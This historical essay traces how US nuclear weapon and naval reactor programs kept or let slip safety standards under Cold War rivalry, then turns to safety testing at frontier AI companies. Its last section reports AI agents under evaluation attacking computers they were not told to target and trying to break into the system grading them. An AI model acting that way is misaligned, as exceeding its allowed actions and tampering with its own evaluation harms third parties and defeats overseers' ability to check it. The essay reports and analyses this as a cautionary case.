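Robert Peurifoy, whose team had put sensing devices into the W49, began exchanging essays on weapon safety with Carl Carlson in July 1966. Thomas Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's branch in Livermore, California, was blunter in an internal memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", where he compared the number of staff who assessed reliability with the number who assessed safety. Stevens recalls that the gap was large but gives no figures. The comparison suggests that few people had the job of finding out how a weapon might go off by accident, though it is a crude measure, since a designer who spent months on a safety switch may not have counted as safety staff.

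Managers recalled the memo and kept a single copy on file. Stevens thought it unfair to Sandia and worried that the laboratory's rivals would use it, though he admits the recall could look like suppressing a dissenting view. Donald Cotter told Brumleve to support his generalities with specific cases. Brumleve rewrote the paper, but Peurifoy, his department manager, still found the evidence too thin to publish.

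Jack Howard, by then Sandia's vice president for weapon development, sent the new version to selected reviewers anyway. In late February 1968 he called together the directors, the safety supervisors and Brumleve for what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety. The Thule crash had happened a month earlier, so the meeting cannot be attributed to the memo alone.

### The Walske standards

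The Pentagon was also reconsidering its limits on the risk of accidents. A typical requirement limited the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a million, but it was unclear whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that handled the Pentagon's dealings with the AEC, saw a political problem. If the limit applied to each weapon, a country with 10,000 weapons would be accepting a one-in-100 chance of a nuclear explosion. The United States had about 31,000 in 1967, which would have made the chance about three in 100.

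Sandia's designers had meant the one-in-a-million limit on the chance of a nuclear detonation to apply to each accident. On 14 March 1968 Walske adopted that limit for fires, crashes and other abnormal conditions, and set a stricter limit of one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime for normal storage and operations. Under the stricter limit, the combined lifetime risk was one in 100,000 for 10,000 weapons and about one in 32,000 for the actual stockpile. Accidents would add to this risk slowly. A hundred accidents, each involving one weapon that just met the standard, would together carry a risk of one in 10,000.

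Walske told the AEC he understood that the standards would not lengthen weapon development or make it more expensive. This was easier to say because he had written them for future weapons, so nobody had to show that the bombs already on alert met them.

### A small group with time to think

In July 1968 Sandia put Stevens in charge of a new nuclear safety department. He remembers asking for about six engineers and two years of funding to find a new design approach. They would either improve safety by orders of magnitude or go back to other work.

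The accidents abroad gave Sandia a motive to develop better safety devices. Goldsboro had also given it a strong motive in 1961, but the laboratory had responded mainly by repairing one type of bomb. By 1968 it also had people to spare, because few new weapons were expected. In the years after Sputnik, the same engineers would have been trying to meet delivery dates. Stevens noticed that the advanced research of the mid-1960s had left Sandia with promising technology that hardly any weapon was using.

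One early project, Crescent, explored a bomb meant to survive almost any accident. Protecting its explosive would have made the bomb heavier and several inches wider, and Stevens thought the Air Force would probably reject it. The project's electrical work was more useful and contributed to later designs.

Stan Spray led the group that sought the new approach. He and Stevens distrusted the tiny accident probabilities that military contractors calculated, because nobody had enough data to support them. To try out such calculations without classified drawings, the department analyzed an imaginary electric stove. Even the stove had far too many possible failures to trace them all. The engineers stopped trying to predict everything a weapon might do in a fire and looked instead for designs whose behavior they could specify in advance and then test.

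They also heated and crushed weapon parts. Insulation that worked at ordinary temperatures could char and begin to conduct electricity, so engineers could not rely on a circuit diagram to predict what would happen in a burning aircraft. According to Weaver, the results shocked even the safety engineers, who set up a "burned board room" to show the damaged parts to visitors. The findings also cast doubt on one of Sandia's new warheads, for the Walleye bomb. Sandia urged the AEC to halt production and recall the five or so finished units for repair, which would cause little disruption because the military had not yet deployed any.

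The group's approach, enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), was ready in 1972. Weaver describes it through three principles:

- **Isolation:** stray energy cannot reach the parts that could start a detonation.
- **Incompatibility:** the signals that arm the weapon are unlike anything an accident would produce.
- **Inoperability:** in a severe accident, the weapon loses its ability to detonate before its other protections fail.

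ENDS made the Walske standards a realistic goal. But Drell, Foster and Townes warned in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990), a report for Congress, that it was physically impossible to confirm such small risks for every contingency.

Even in these years, some programs were rushed. In May 1972 an Army safety committee reviewed the equipment that connected nuclear warheads to the missiles of a planned antimissile system. The Army had not acted on most of the about one hundred recommendations the committee had made in four earlier reviews. This time the committee concluded unanimously that the equipment would not prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident.

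The finding threatened a schedule that mattered to arms talks with Moscow, and the Army appealed to Walske. He asked whether anyone could support the Army's risk estimate. After a silence, Stevens replied that Sandia's experiments suggested the hardware would behave unpredictably in an accident. Walske ordered a special assessment. Engineers corrected some faults but had no time to correct others. The Army kept its schedule by agreeing to an inconvenient procedure in which crews would not connect a warhead until its missile was about to go into the silo.

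### The Fowler letter

New weapons could be built with ENDS, but thousands already in service lacked it. Peurifoy became a director of weapon development in September 1973, and by the end of the year he had concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a high safety risk. He proposed retrofitting four types of older bomb, and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

Sandia's top managers heard the proposal on 1 February 1974. Two other vice presidents, Thomas Cook and Albert Narath, successfully argued against it. They said that a retrofit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. The last point was somewhat persuasive because the laboratory had just been through its only major layoff.

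Fowler and Peurifoy then took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who headed the AEC's military division, and got little response. On 15 November 1974 Fowler put their concerns in writing. He recommended that over the next ten years the government retire or retrofit seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others with new designs. In the meantime, he wanted the Secretary of Defense to be told of the risk and these weapons to be on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

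Cotter, who had championed safety switches in 1955, was now the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons. He and Graves came to Sandia to see the burned hardware and, according to Stevens, reacted angrily. Stevens is not a neutral source, since his own department had done the research, but Cotter did have reason to be annoyed. Fowler was asking him to tell the Secretary of Defense, before any replacement was available, that weapons on alert every day were unsafe.

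Stevens compares the letter's influence to that of the Klee report of 1957. But the laboratories answered the Klee report with a plan within about a year, while technicians did not begin modifying weapons until ten years after the Fowler letter. A senior Air Force official backed the earlier review, which concerned weapons still in development that were much cheaper to change. Fowler was a laboratory executive writing about weapons that the services already owned and considered good enough.

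### Ten years of studies

The main official response was a joint study of the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976. Stevens considers the demand for more studies largely a delaying tactic, but he praises the quality of this one. The military services and the laboratories chose participants for their technical ability, and Spray and a colleague persuaded them to judge every weapon by the same method. The study gave later planners an agreed list of priorities.

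As an Air Force colonel on Cotter's staff, Richard Brodie acted to make insensitive high explosive (IHE) mandatory in the B77, the only new weapon then in development. After retiring from the service, he joined Sandia, where in 1977 he drew up a plan for which weapons the government could retire, retrofit or replace with the factory capacity it already planned to have.

The Pentagon endorsed the goal in March 1979 but preferred replacing older weapons to retrofitting them. It would allow retrofits only if they did not interfere with the production of new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofit programs, asked for more study of ten weapon systems and wanted to leave out seventeen. Only three retrofit programs went ahead, although early retirements and changes in deployment helped achieve the plan's aims for six weapons.

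Replacement was a reasonable policy as long as the new bombs arrived. Taking apart old bombs left a factory with less capacity to build new ones, and a new design could include several improvements at once. But the government had already cancelled the B77 in December 1977 because of its cost. Designers at Livermore blamed ENDS for pricing new weapons "out of the market". Later reviews attributed the B77's cost to its many new technologies, and Drell and colleagues called ENDS "relatively simple and inexpensive".

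Money was the next obstacle. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told a House committee that the budget did not include the funds requested for the improvement program, but that he hoped the 1982 budget would. Peurifoy kept briefing officials, including the Air Force's inspector general, Howard Leaf, in January 1981. Leaf's interest led to better firefighting at bomber bases and changes in how alert crews started their engines. These measures made a fire less likely to reach a weapon but did not change the weapons themselves.

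Leaf also asked Harold Smith, an Air Force consultant, for a second opinion. Smith argued that a fire would cause short circuits that made an old weapon useless, so the problem was reliability. Stevens calls this naive. Smith may have been right about many fires, but a one-in-a-million standard required him to be right about nearly all of them.

Technicians began modifying weapons in 1984. The next year, a presidential task force under William Clark noted that the government had known since 1973 how to improve the stockpile, and found the delay "distressing".

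### What the build-up brought

The arms build-up of the early 1980s funded new weapons equipped with ENDS. By 1990, 52 percent of the stockpile had it. Since the program carried out only three retrofits, most of that progress probably came from new production. Without the build-up, the services might have kept more of their old weapons for longer.

New production also competed with safety work. The full version of the Drell panel's report found that the improvement program had a limited budget and had given priority to making new weapons. The services kept older weapons in use until the new ones were ready. The share of weapons with ENDS rose by an average of four percentage points a year from 1977 to 1990. At that pace, equipping the remaining 48 percent, or roughly 10,000 weapons, would have taken another twelve years.

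A count of weapons with ENDS may overstate the protection. The aging F-4 fighter-bombers that were to carry the first such weapon, the B61-5, could not make full use of the new system, and the proposed rules waived part of the protection while the aircraft were on alert. Sandia objected in December 1977, pointing out that electrical faults in F-4s had already caused several incidents. A review recommended approving the rules anyway. Sandia did not pursue the matter, partly because, Stevens believes, the F-4s would soon give up their nuclear role.

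IHE spread more slowly than ENDS. A team from Sandia and Los Alamos had recommended it in April 1972 to prevent plutonium contamination. According to Drell and colleagues, ordinary explosive could detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, whereas IHE needed one at 1,200 or more. Few crashing aircraft would reach that speed. But IHE has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as ordinary explosive.

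The Senate Armed Services Committee urged in 1978 that all future nuclear weapons use insensitive high explosive (IHE), and the first weapon with it entered the stockpile the next year. In 1983 the Pentagon and the Energy Department, which had taken over the AEC's weapons work, agreed to use IHE in new weapons unless military requirements ruled it out. By the start of 1990 only a quarter of the stockpile had it. The two large exceptions were artillery shells, which had little room for a bulkier explosive, and submarine missiles.

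### Range or safety on Trident II

Engineers had designed the Navy's earlier submarine missiles before insensitive high explosive (IHE) was available. The W88 warhead for the new Trident II missile could have used either IHE or conventional high explosive, and the Navy's program chose the conventional explosive in 1983.

Drell and colleagues report two reasons for the choice. The first was that the Navy wanted the missile to fly as far as possible with a full load of eight warheads. With IHE, the Navy would have had to carry seven warheads, use somewhat less powerful ones, or lose perhaps 10 percent of the range. A shorter range would have put some targets out of reach or reduced the area of ocean where submarines could operate.

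The second reason was that the safety benefit seemed insignificant, because submarine missiles were isolated from the public both at sea and during handling. The accident record partly supports this argument, since most of the official accidents involved aircraft, which did not carry Trident missiles.

The panel worried more about an accident while crews were loading a missile into a submarine. The warheads sat close to a rocket stage whose propellant could detonate, which might set off the explosive in the warheads. A safer propellant for that stage would have shortened the missile's range by less than 4 percent.

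The panel argued that the reasons for the 1983 decision were disappearing, though it did not say the decision had been wrong at the time. Further arms agreements would probably leave each missile with fewer warheads, and a lighter missile with both the safer explosive and the safer propellant could fly even farther than the existing one. Production of the W88 had barely started and had stopped because the plant that made its plutonium parts had shut down. The panel called for the government to gather more data on the risk and compare it with the cost and delay of a redesign before deciding. A new warhead would also have needed nuclear tests, which tied the decision to the dispute over a test ban.

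In 1983 the Navy chose range over safety even though it faced no crisis deadline, whereas the racing models suggest more care outside an acute race. A long, predictable rivalry was enough to keep military performance ahead of safety in the design requirements.

### How SRAM-A came off alert

The hardest case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried to attack ground targets. Its W69 warhead had no ENDS. According to Drell and colleagues, the main fear was a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber beside the runway. Either could scatter plutonium or possibly cause a nuclear detonation. Experts had been raising such concerns since 1974.

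Replacement was again the preferred remedy, but Sandia's timeline lists several cancelled replacement efforts. The official safety review group accepted the missile, although the Energy Department's representative dissented because it did not meet the standards. The Drell panel later criticized the makeup of such groups. The service that would use the weapon always supplied the chair, and most members usually reported to that service. An officer who voted against a weapon could be risking his career.

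In February 1988 Peurifoy, now a vice president, invited the Energy Department's acting weapons chief, Troy Wade, to bring senior officials to Sandia for a briefing, but received no reply. The next month Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the department's undersecretary, who agreed that it was serious and referred him back to Wade. Shortly before leaving office in 1989, Welber signed another letter. His staff had addressed it to the undersecretary, but he softened the wording and sent it to Wade to keep good relations with the office immediately above him. This letter also went unanswered.

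The complaint finally got past these officials by luck. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989 while campaigning for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing and asked whether the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Glenn, who was about to travel with Watkins, said he would raise it. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had led a 1988 review of the Energy Department's safety management, was then hired to brief Watkins and the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney. Officials ordered a formal study of the missile that autumn.

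In the spring of 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress that they were concerned about the missile's safety. One of them, Sandia's president Narath, had helped defeat the retrofit proposal in 1974. On 25 May R. Jeffrey Smith reported in the Washington Post that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. On 8 June Cheney announced that the Air Force would take it off alert. The formal study, finished in July, also found that the missile was not safe enough, and in December Cheney made the ban on peacetime alert permanent.

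### What finally made the difference

Better computer models mattered most for weapons other than the SRAM-A. From the late 1980s, new supercomputers at least a hundred times as powerful as their predecessors let the laboratories simulate accidents in three dimensions. These simulations led to the 1990 alarm over artillery shells, and the Drell panel praised the quick repair as exemplary. The danger of a fire near a SRAM-A was clear without them, because Sandia had been displaying burned electrical parts since the early 1970s.

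Outside reviewers made the problem harder to ignore. The Clark task force's report led to a joint council of the two departments in 1987, which had a duty to consider safety. Moe's group warned in 1988 that "attention to safety has waned", and Moe raised the issue with two cabinet secretaries. Five years of reviews gave officials the evidence and channels they needed to act, but they had not taken any SRAM-As off alert when the Post's story appeared.

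Publicity best explains the timing. Six months after the Berlin Wall opened, the Pentagon reportedly chose to keep the missile on alert, so the easing of the Cold War was not enough by itself. Cheney changed course within two weeks of the story, before the study was finished. Even so, the story probably brought the decision forward by less than sixteen months, since all the bombers came off alert in September 1991.

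Retirements probably did the most to make the stockpile as a whole safer. The number of American warheads fell by about a fifth between 1987 and 1991. If, for example, 52 of every 100 weapons had ENDS and the services retired 20 of those without it, the share with ENDS would rise to 65 percent without any retrofits. The actual retirements must have included some modern weapons, so the real effect was smaller. Retirement also removed old weapons without competing for factory space or research money.

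It also removed a danger that remained when weapons were taken off alert. Cheney's order applied in peacetime, but the Air Force could still keep the SRAM-A in reserve for war. Drell and colleagues objected that crews might have to load these missiles again in a severe crisis, when people and equipment would be under the greatest stress.

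## Different safety records within one rivalry: submarines and plutonium reactors

Robert Peurifoy needed a visiting senator's help to get his warning about the SRAM-A past the officials above him. Hyman Rickover, who ran the American Navy's reactor program, could make a shipyard tear out finished work if he suspected a flaw. The Soviet navy, which built nuclear submarines during the same rivalry, had many more reactor accidents than the American Navy.

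Comparing programs within one rivalry helps separate the effects of racing from those of institutions. The comparison is imperfect because the programs also differed in funding, technology and how much they disclosed.

### Rickover's reactors

In 1948, Rickover, an engineering officer, set up the organization now called Naval Reactors. Its first submarine, *Nautilus*, began sea trials in January 1955. Nuclear engines need no air, so a submarine can run fast underwater for as long as its fuel lasts.

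Rickover's nuclear submarine program moved quickly. The foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), by a submarine officer who worked with Rickover from 1947, describes him pushing industry to its technical limit, perhaps partly for fear that the Soviet navy would get there first. His team built *Nautilus* and a land prototype of its reactor at nearly the same time, much as the missile programs later overlapped development and production. *Nautilus* took about two and a half years from keel-laying to sea trials. K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine with ballistic missiles, took just over two years from keel-laying to commissioning, so building speed alone does not explain their different safety records.

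A larger difference was how Rickover treated doubtful work. His own representatives in shipyards and factories reported to him every week, and inspectors X-rayed large sections of pipe. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003), Bowman, a later head of the program, told Congress that its engineers first work out which solutions are technically acceptable, then look for one that fits the budget and schedule, and ask for more time or money if they need it. Bowman was defending his own organization, but the foreword's author, who is often scathing about Rickover, also recalls him spending whatever time and money it took to get things right.

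Rickover put similar effort into training. From 1949 he sent engineering officers he had selected to a graduate program in nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*. Other officers learned to operate the land-based prototypes.

### K-19

The Soviet Union wanted a submarine to match the American Polaris, according to *The Widowmaker*, a history in the US National Security Agency's Cryptologic Almanac. The Soviet submarine K-19 joined the fleet in November 1960, the month of the first Polaris patrol.

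A submarine reactor needs emergency cooling because it still produces heat after it shuts down. According to Povl Ølgaard's *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (1996), this heat starts at 6 to 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power and is still about 0.5 percent a day later. A reactor that had been running at 70 megawatts would at first produce more than four megawatts of heat, enough to melt the fuel if cooling stopped.

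Some of Ølgaard's sources say K-19 had no emergency cooling system because installing one would have delayed the submarine. Another says it had one that did not work. Associated Press reporter Matt Bivens interviewed the captain and crew for *Submarine Crew's Bravery, Sacrifice Told After 3 Decades* (1993), and his account supports the first version.

On 4 July 1961, during an exercise in the North Atlantic, a pipe in one reactor's cooling system failed. The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, at first kept going at full speed. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel reached 800 °C. Teams of three men in raincoats and gas masks took turns of five to ten minutes in the reactor compartment, welding together a cooling system that used the ship's drinking water. They saved the submarine, but Bivens reports that 22 of the 139 men on board died of radiation poisoning, eight within days and the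 others within two years. Ølgaard found one estimate as high as 30.

Sources disagree about why the pipe broke. Bivens writes that a welder let solder drip onto it during construction. Robertson, in *Beyond Chernobyl*, also blames the welders, but he gives the same wrong date for the accident as Bivens, 4 June, so he may have relied on the same account. Ølgaard reports that the gauges failed during the first pressure test and the pressure rose to about 400 atmospheres, twice the design limit. The captain in charge did not tell his superiors, so nobody made the necessary repairs.

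Any shipyard could have a careless welder, though inspections as strict as Rickover's might have found the damage. If the second explanation is right, the Soviet program had a more serious problem, because an officer knew that the reactor had been overstressed and kept quiet. He may have expected to be punished for the delay.

The Soviet navy also had a warning before K-19 entered service in November 1960. In October, a steam generator leaked on another submarine, K-8, and the valves that should have contained the leak failed. By one account, the crew had to improvise an emergency water supply to cool the reactor.

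Senior officials could also overrule a captain who put his crew's safety first. When the submarine K-8 caught fire in 1970, its captain moved 43 men to a Bulgarian cargo ship. Moscow ordered him to send them back to try to save the submarine, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Families of Russian Sub Casualties Need Help* (2005). K-8 sank with 22 men, including the captain.

### Counting reactor accidents

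Ølgaard compared accidents on nuclear ships up to the mid-1990s. He counted an accident as severe if it sank the ship, put it out of service, forced the navy to replace its reactors or killed more than five people. His Western figures cover the United States, Britain and France.

| | Soviet and Russian ships | Western ships |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years of operation | 7,700 | 4,100 |
| All accidents and incidents | 35 | 6 |
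| Severe accidents | 20 | 3 |
| Reactor accidents | 16 | 0 |

At the Soviet rate, the Western navies could have expected eight or nine reactor accidents, and the chance of having none would have been about one in 5,000. Most Soviet submarines had two reactors, so the gap would be even wider per submarine.

Ølgaard warns that the American navy may simply have been better at avoiding publicity. But it would have had to hide eight or nine reactor accidents to match the Soviet rate, and damaged reactors are hard to hide. Ølgaard could link many of the Soviet navy's accidents to reactors it had dumped at sea or left in damaged submarines.

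The American program was more open with its historians, though within limits. For *Nuclear Navy* (1974), Rickover gave Hewlett and Duncan full access to his files and staff, and he agreed to review their manuscript only for secrets and factual errors. They still had to leave out classified engineering details, and they worked for the AEC, which was a partner in the program. The Soviet government kept the K-19 accident secret until 1990. Former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged this in a letter described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize*. Secrecy continued after the Soviet Union ended. Bellona (2003), an environmental group, recounts how one of its researchers spent 11 months in custody after writing about the Russian fleet from open sources. A court later acquitted him.

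An acute race cannot explain most of the Soviet accidents, because at least twelve of the sixteen reactor accidents happened in 1964 or later, when the fleet was larger but the competition was steadier, at least from Washington's point of view. All five cases of a runaway chain reaction happened while the reactor was shut down, and Ølgaard attributes them to human error and missing instruments. The habits that made K-19 dangerous evidently continued after the rush to build it had ended.

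Technology explains some of the difference. Four of the nine cooling accidents involved reactors cooled by liquid metal, which could solidify in the pipes. The reactors in the first two Soviet nuclear submarines were so unsatisfactory that the navy replaced them without an accident prompting it to. A richer country might have spent longer on prototypes.

Comparing Rickover's program with the Army's partly controls for wealth, since both had the backing of the same government and access to the same national expertise. In 1961 the Army's SL-1 reactor in Idaho had a runaway chain reaction that killed three people. One accident proves little, and SL-1 was a different kind of reactor from Rickover's, but American money and technology were not enough to guarantee safety.

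### Thresher and SUBSAFE

Rickover was responsible for nuclear propulsion, not for the whole submarine. On 10 April 1963 USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class, sank during a test dive after a nine-month overhaul, killing all 129 people on board. *Thresher* was the first nuclear submarine lost at sea, according to Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's engineering organization.

*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A joint in the seawater piping probably failed, flooding the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The shutdown may have protected the reactor, but the crew needed its power to drive the submarine upward. Ice then probably blocked the air lines used to empty the ballast tanks.

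*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the overhaul, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard. The submarine still went to sea, although this result implied more than 400 weak joints in all, or more than 200 if the true share was half as high.

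The Thresher's crew may not have been ready either. The officer who supervised the overhaul thought the crew needed more training time, and the court of inquiry later agreed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017). The overhaul spanned the Cuban missile crisis, but Sullivan does not connect the schedule with the Soviet Union. A shipyard with no foreign rival could have put the same condition on the tests.

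The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and in June 1963 it created a safety program called SUBSAFE. The program covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover from flooding. Before a submarine can operate without restrictions, the Navy must have records of the materials, work and tests for every critical part. A part with a missing record fails certification, even if the work was good.

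SUBSAFE also separates jobs that can conflict. As Sullivan described it in 2003, program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, a separate technical authority decides whether a submarine may deviate from the standards, and a third office audits the work. A manager trying to meet a sailing date should therefore not be able to limit inspections the way the shipyard did with *Thresher*.

Sullivan counts sixteen American submarines lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963, or one every three years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen more by 2003. It lost one, USS *Scorpion*, in 1968, with 99 men. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan says the program would not have prevented the loss.

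That comparison probably gives SUBSAFE too much credit. The earlier period included two world wars, when the Navy had to train many crews quickly, and some of the losses were not caused by leaking pipes. The U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher (SSN 593)* describes two submarines that sank in the 1920s after other ships rammed them. Better navigation, training and hull design would have reduced losses even without SUBSAFE. Still, the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

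A review in the mid-1980s found that people in the program had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Sullivan attributes this to complacency from past success, not to pressure from Soviet competition, although the review took place toward the end of a renewed arms build-up. The Navy set up the independent safety office in September 1985, so that office cannot explain the program's first two decades without a loss.

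### Windscale

The two plutonium reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, were known as piles. According to Nuclear Engineering International, fans blew air through each graphite core and up a tall chimney to remove about 100 megawatts of heat. Any radioactive material that leaked from the fuel could escape the same way.

Britain was in a hurry from the start. According to *Windscale fire*, an online history, the physicist William Penney, who led the country's bomb program, argued that a country had to build an atomic bomb to count as a first-class power. In 1950 engineers decided to trim metal from the fins of the fuel cartridges to make the first pile work better. Lowry (2017), quoting the official historian Lorna Arnold, recounts that staff did this beside the reactor because the schedule left no time to return the cartridges to the factory.

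By 1957 the government also wanted tritium for hydrogen bombs, which it hoped to test before an international ban could stop it. The piles were not designed to make tritium. To produce it, operators added cartridges containing lithium. Lithium absorbs neutrons, so the rest of the load had to be more reactive. *Windscale 1957, Lorna Arnold* (RogerBW, 2015), a review of Arnold's history, gives the demand for tritium and the designers' ignorance of Wigner energy as the two principal causes of the accident.

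Wigner energy builds up in graphite as neutrons knock its atoms out of place, and it can escape suddenly as heat. Once operators discovered this, they began heating the core periodically to release the energy under control. RogerBW describes the process as always rather experimental. Earlier releases had sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and the temperature sensors were placed for normal operation, so they could miss the hottest spots. Production continued despite these reasons for caution.

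In October 1957 the core of Pile 1 caught fire after one of these releases and burned for three days. The authorities stopped the sale of milk from nearby farms, and Batten (2011) notes that farmers received compensation.

Filters at the top of the chimneys limited the release. The physicist John Cockcroft, who headed Britain's atomic research establishment, had insisted on them after construction had begun. Colleagues called them "Cockcroft's folly" because they seemed an expensive afterthought. In 1957 they caught much of the radioactive dust, though less of the iodine that contaminated the milk. Cockcroft had used his authority to add this safeguard despite the hurry, but nobody used comparable authority to stop the changes to the reactor's load.

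Penney led the official inquiry, although his bomb program had needed the tritium. The government withheld his full report for thirty years and published a white paper that criticized some Windscale staff. Arnold, who had access to closed records, contradicts the white paper in her history, according to Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out*.

Windscale shows that an elected government with a relatively free press could also let safety margins shrink to meet a weapons deadline. The same hurry produced Violet Club, the unsatisfactory interim bomb. But Britain also had less money than the United States, and a 1946 American law had cut it off from most American nuclear information. More time might not have taught the designers about Wigner energy before they built the piles, but it could have let the operators install more sensors and learn how the new load behaved.

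### Holding standards in a race

The Polaris submarines are the closest test of whether a program can keep its safety standards in an acute race. The United States built 41 missile submarines in what The New York Review of Books calls a "crash program". Vice Admiral William Raborn ran it, and Rickover's organization supplied the reactors. The early missiles and many of their warheads proved unreliable, but the reactors on the same submarines had no accidents.

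This comparison holds the country, the rival and much of the deadline pressure constant. It does not control for the difficulty of the work, because the Navy had been running reactors at sea since 1955 and the missile was new. Crews would also soon notice a reactor fault because they used the reactor on every voyage, whereas a corroded warhead could go unnoticed for years.

The lack of reactor accidents during the acute phase is not strong evidence by itself. If American ships had accumulated 100 reactor-years by the end of 1962, the expected number of accidents at the average Soviet rate would have been only 0.2. Rickover's willingness to delay work and replace suspect parts while trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union is better evidence. It shows that a strong authority can hold standards during an acute race, at least for one technology under its full control.

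Rickover was independent of his superiors, but he was not an outside reviewer, since he held posts in both the Navy and the AEC and was responsible for both building the reactors and keeping them safe. Sandia's designers, by contrast, had to answer to outside reviewers. Bowman defends the Navy's arrangement by arguing that safety should be everyone's job, though he also keeps a small group to check that the system works.

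The arrangement was safer than it sounds because Rickover had strong reasons to avoid accidents. According to the foreword in Duncan's book, he knew that even a small accident would give his enemies an excuse to remove him and could seriously delay the project. A manager with the same powers but a career that depended mainly on delivery dates might have compromised on safety.

Rickover also personally chose his headquarters staff and interviewed every officer who wanted to join the program. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* credits the interviews with producing exceptional officers, but the foreword's author recalls that the questions were capricious and the rejected candidates were just as good. Long service may have mattered more. The Navy normally rotated its officers, but by 2003 the senior managers at Naval Reactors had spent an average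 of more than 25 years in the program. An engineer who helped design a component could still be responsible for it years later.

None of this would have lasted without political protection. In 1953 the Navy passed over Rickover for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire two years before *Nautilus* went to sea. The Senate held up the whole promotion list until the Secretary of the Navy ordered a special board, which promoted him. Congress valued him because his machinery worked, and fear of losing the lead to the Soviet Union probably made Congress more willing to overrule the Navy.

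His power also had drawbacks. He led by fear, got rid of every likely successor and stayed until he was 82, despite his failing abilities. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order preserving the authority of his office, and Congress later wrote it into law. His successors serve eight-year terms.

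## Safety testing at frontier AI companies, and how far the weapons record applies

Rickover built the Navy's reactors and also judged whether they were safe. Similarly, frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind design their own models, choose most of the tests and usually decide when a model is ready. All three have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company continues training it or releases it.

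These companies compete for customers, investors and staff. In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. The signatures are good evidence that the pressure exists, but the statement does not identify any test a company skipped because of it.

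### Shorter tests and conditional promises

The most specific account of hurried testing concerns OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because a computer can run a fixed list of questions overnight, while testers who don't yet know what to look for still need time to explore.

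Some reports on safety tests came late or not at all. TechCrunch reported in spring 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later, having called the first release experimental. OpenAI published no such document for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Either explanation may be reasonable for a particular model, but each company decides for itself what counts as "experimental" or "frontier", so a company in a hurry could use these labels to justify delaying or skipping a report.

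Some frameworks also let a company change its own safety requirements if a rival is careless. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor was already creating a serious danger, the risk it added itself would be small.

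That reasoning works if nearly all the danger comes from the least careful company, but not if each careless company adds its own chance of an accident, as each additional bomber on alert did. The Pentagon's 1960 directive had a looser exception, calling for maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements". OpenAI's clause is better in one respect, because OpenAI has promised to say when it uses it.

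The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index rated seven AI companies on their preparedness for extreme risks from future systems, and none scored above a D (scores reproduced in Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). The institute is not neutral, since it published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. The grades cover strategy and research as well as testing. They also cannot show that competition caused the poor results, because the index includes no AI companies without competitors for comparison.

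It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a safety team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). By contrast, historians can establish from Sandia's records that its safety division shifted to working on locks in 1963. For OpenAI, it would be more useful to know whether the same people still have the time and authority to do the assessments, which an organization chart would not show.

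### An accident during testing

While OpenAI was evaluating its models in the summer of 2026, they attacked computers belonging to others. The incident is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to break into the system grading their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

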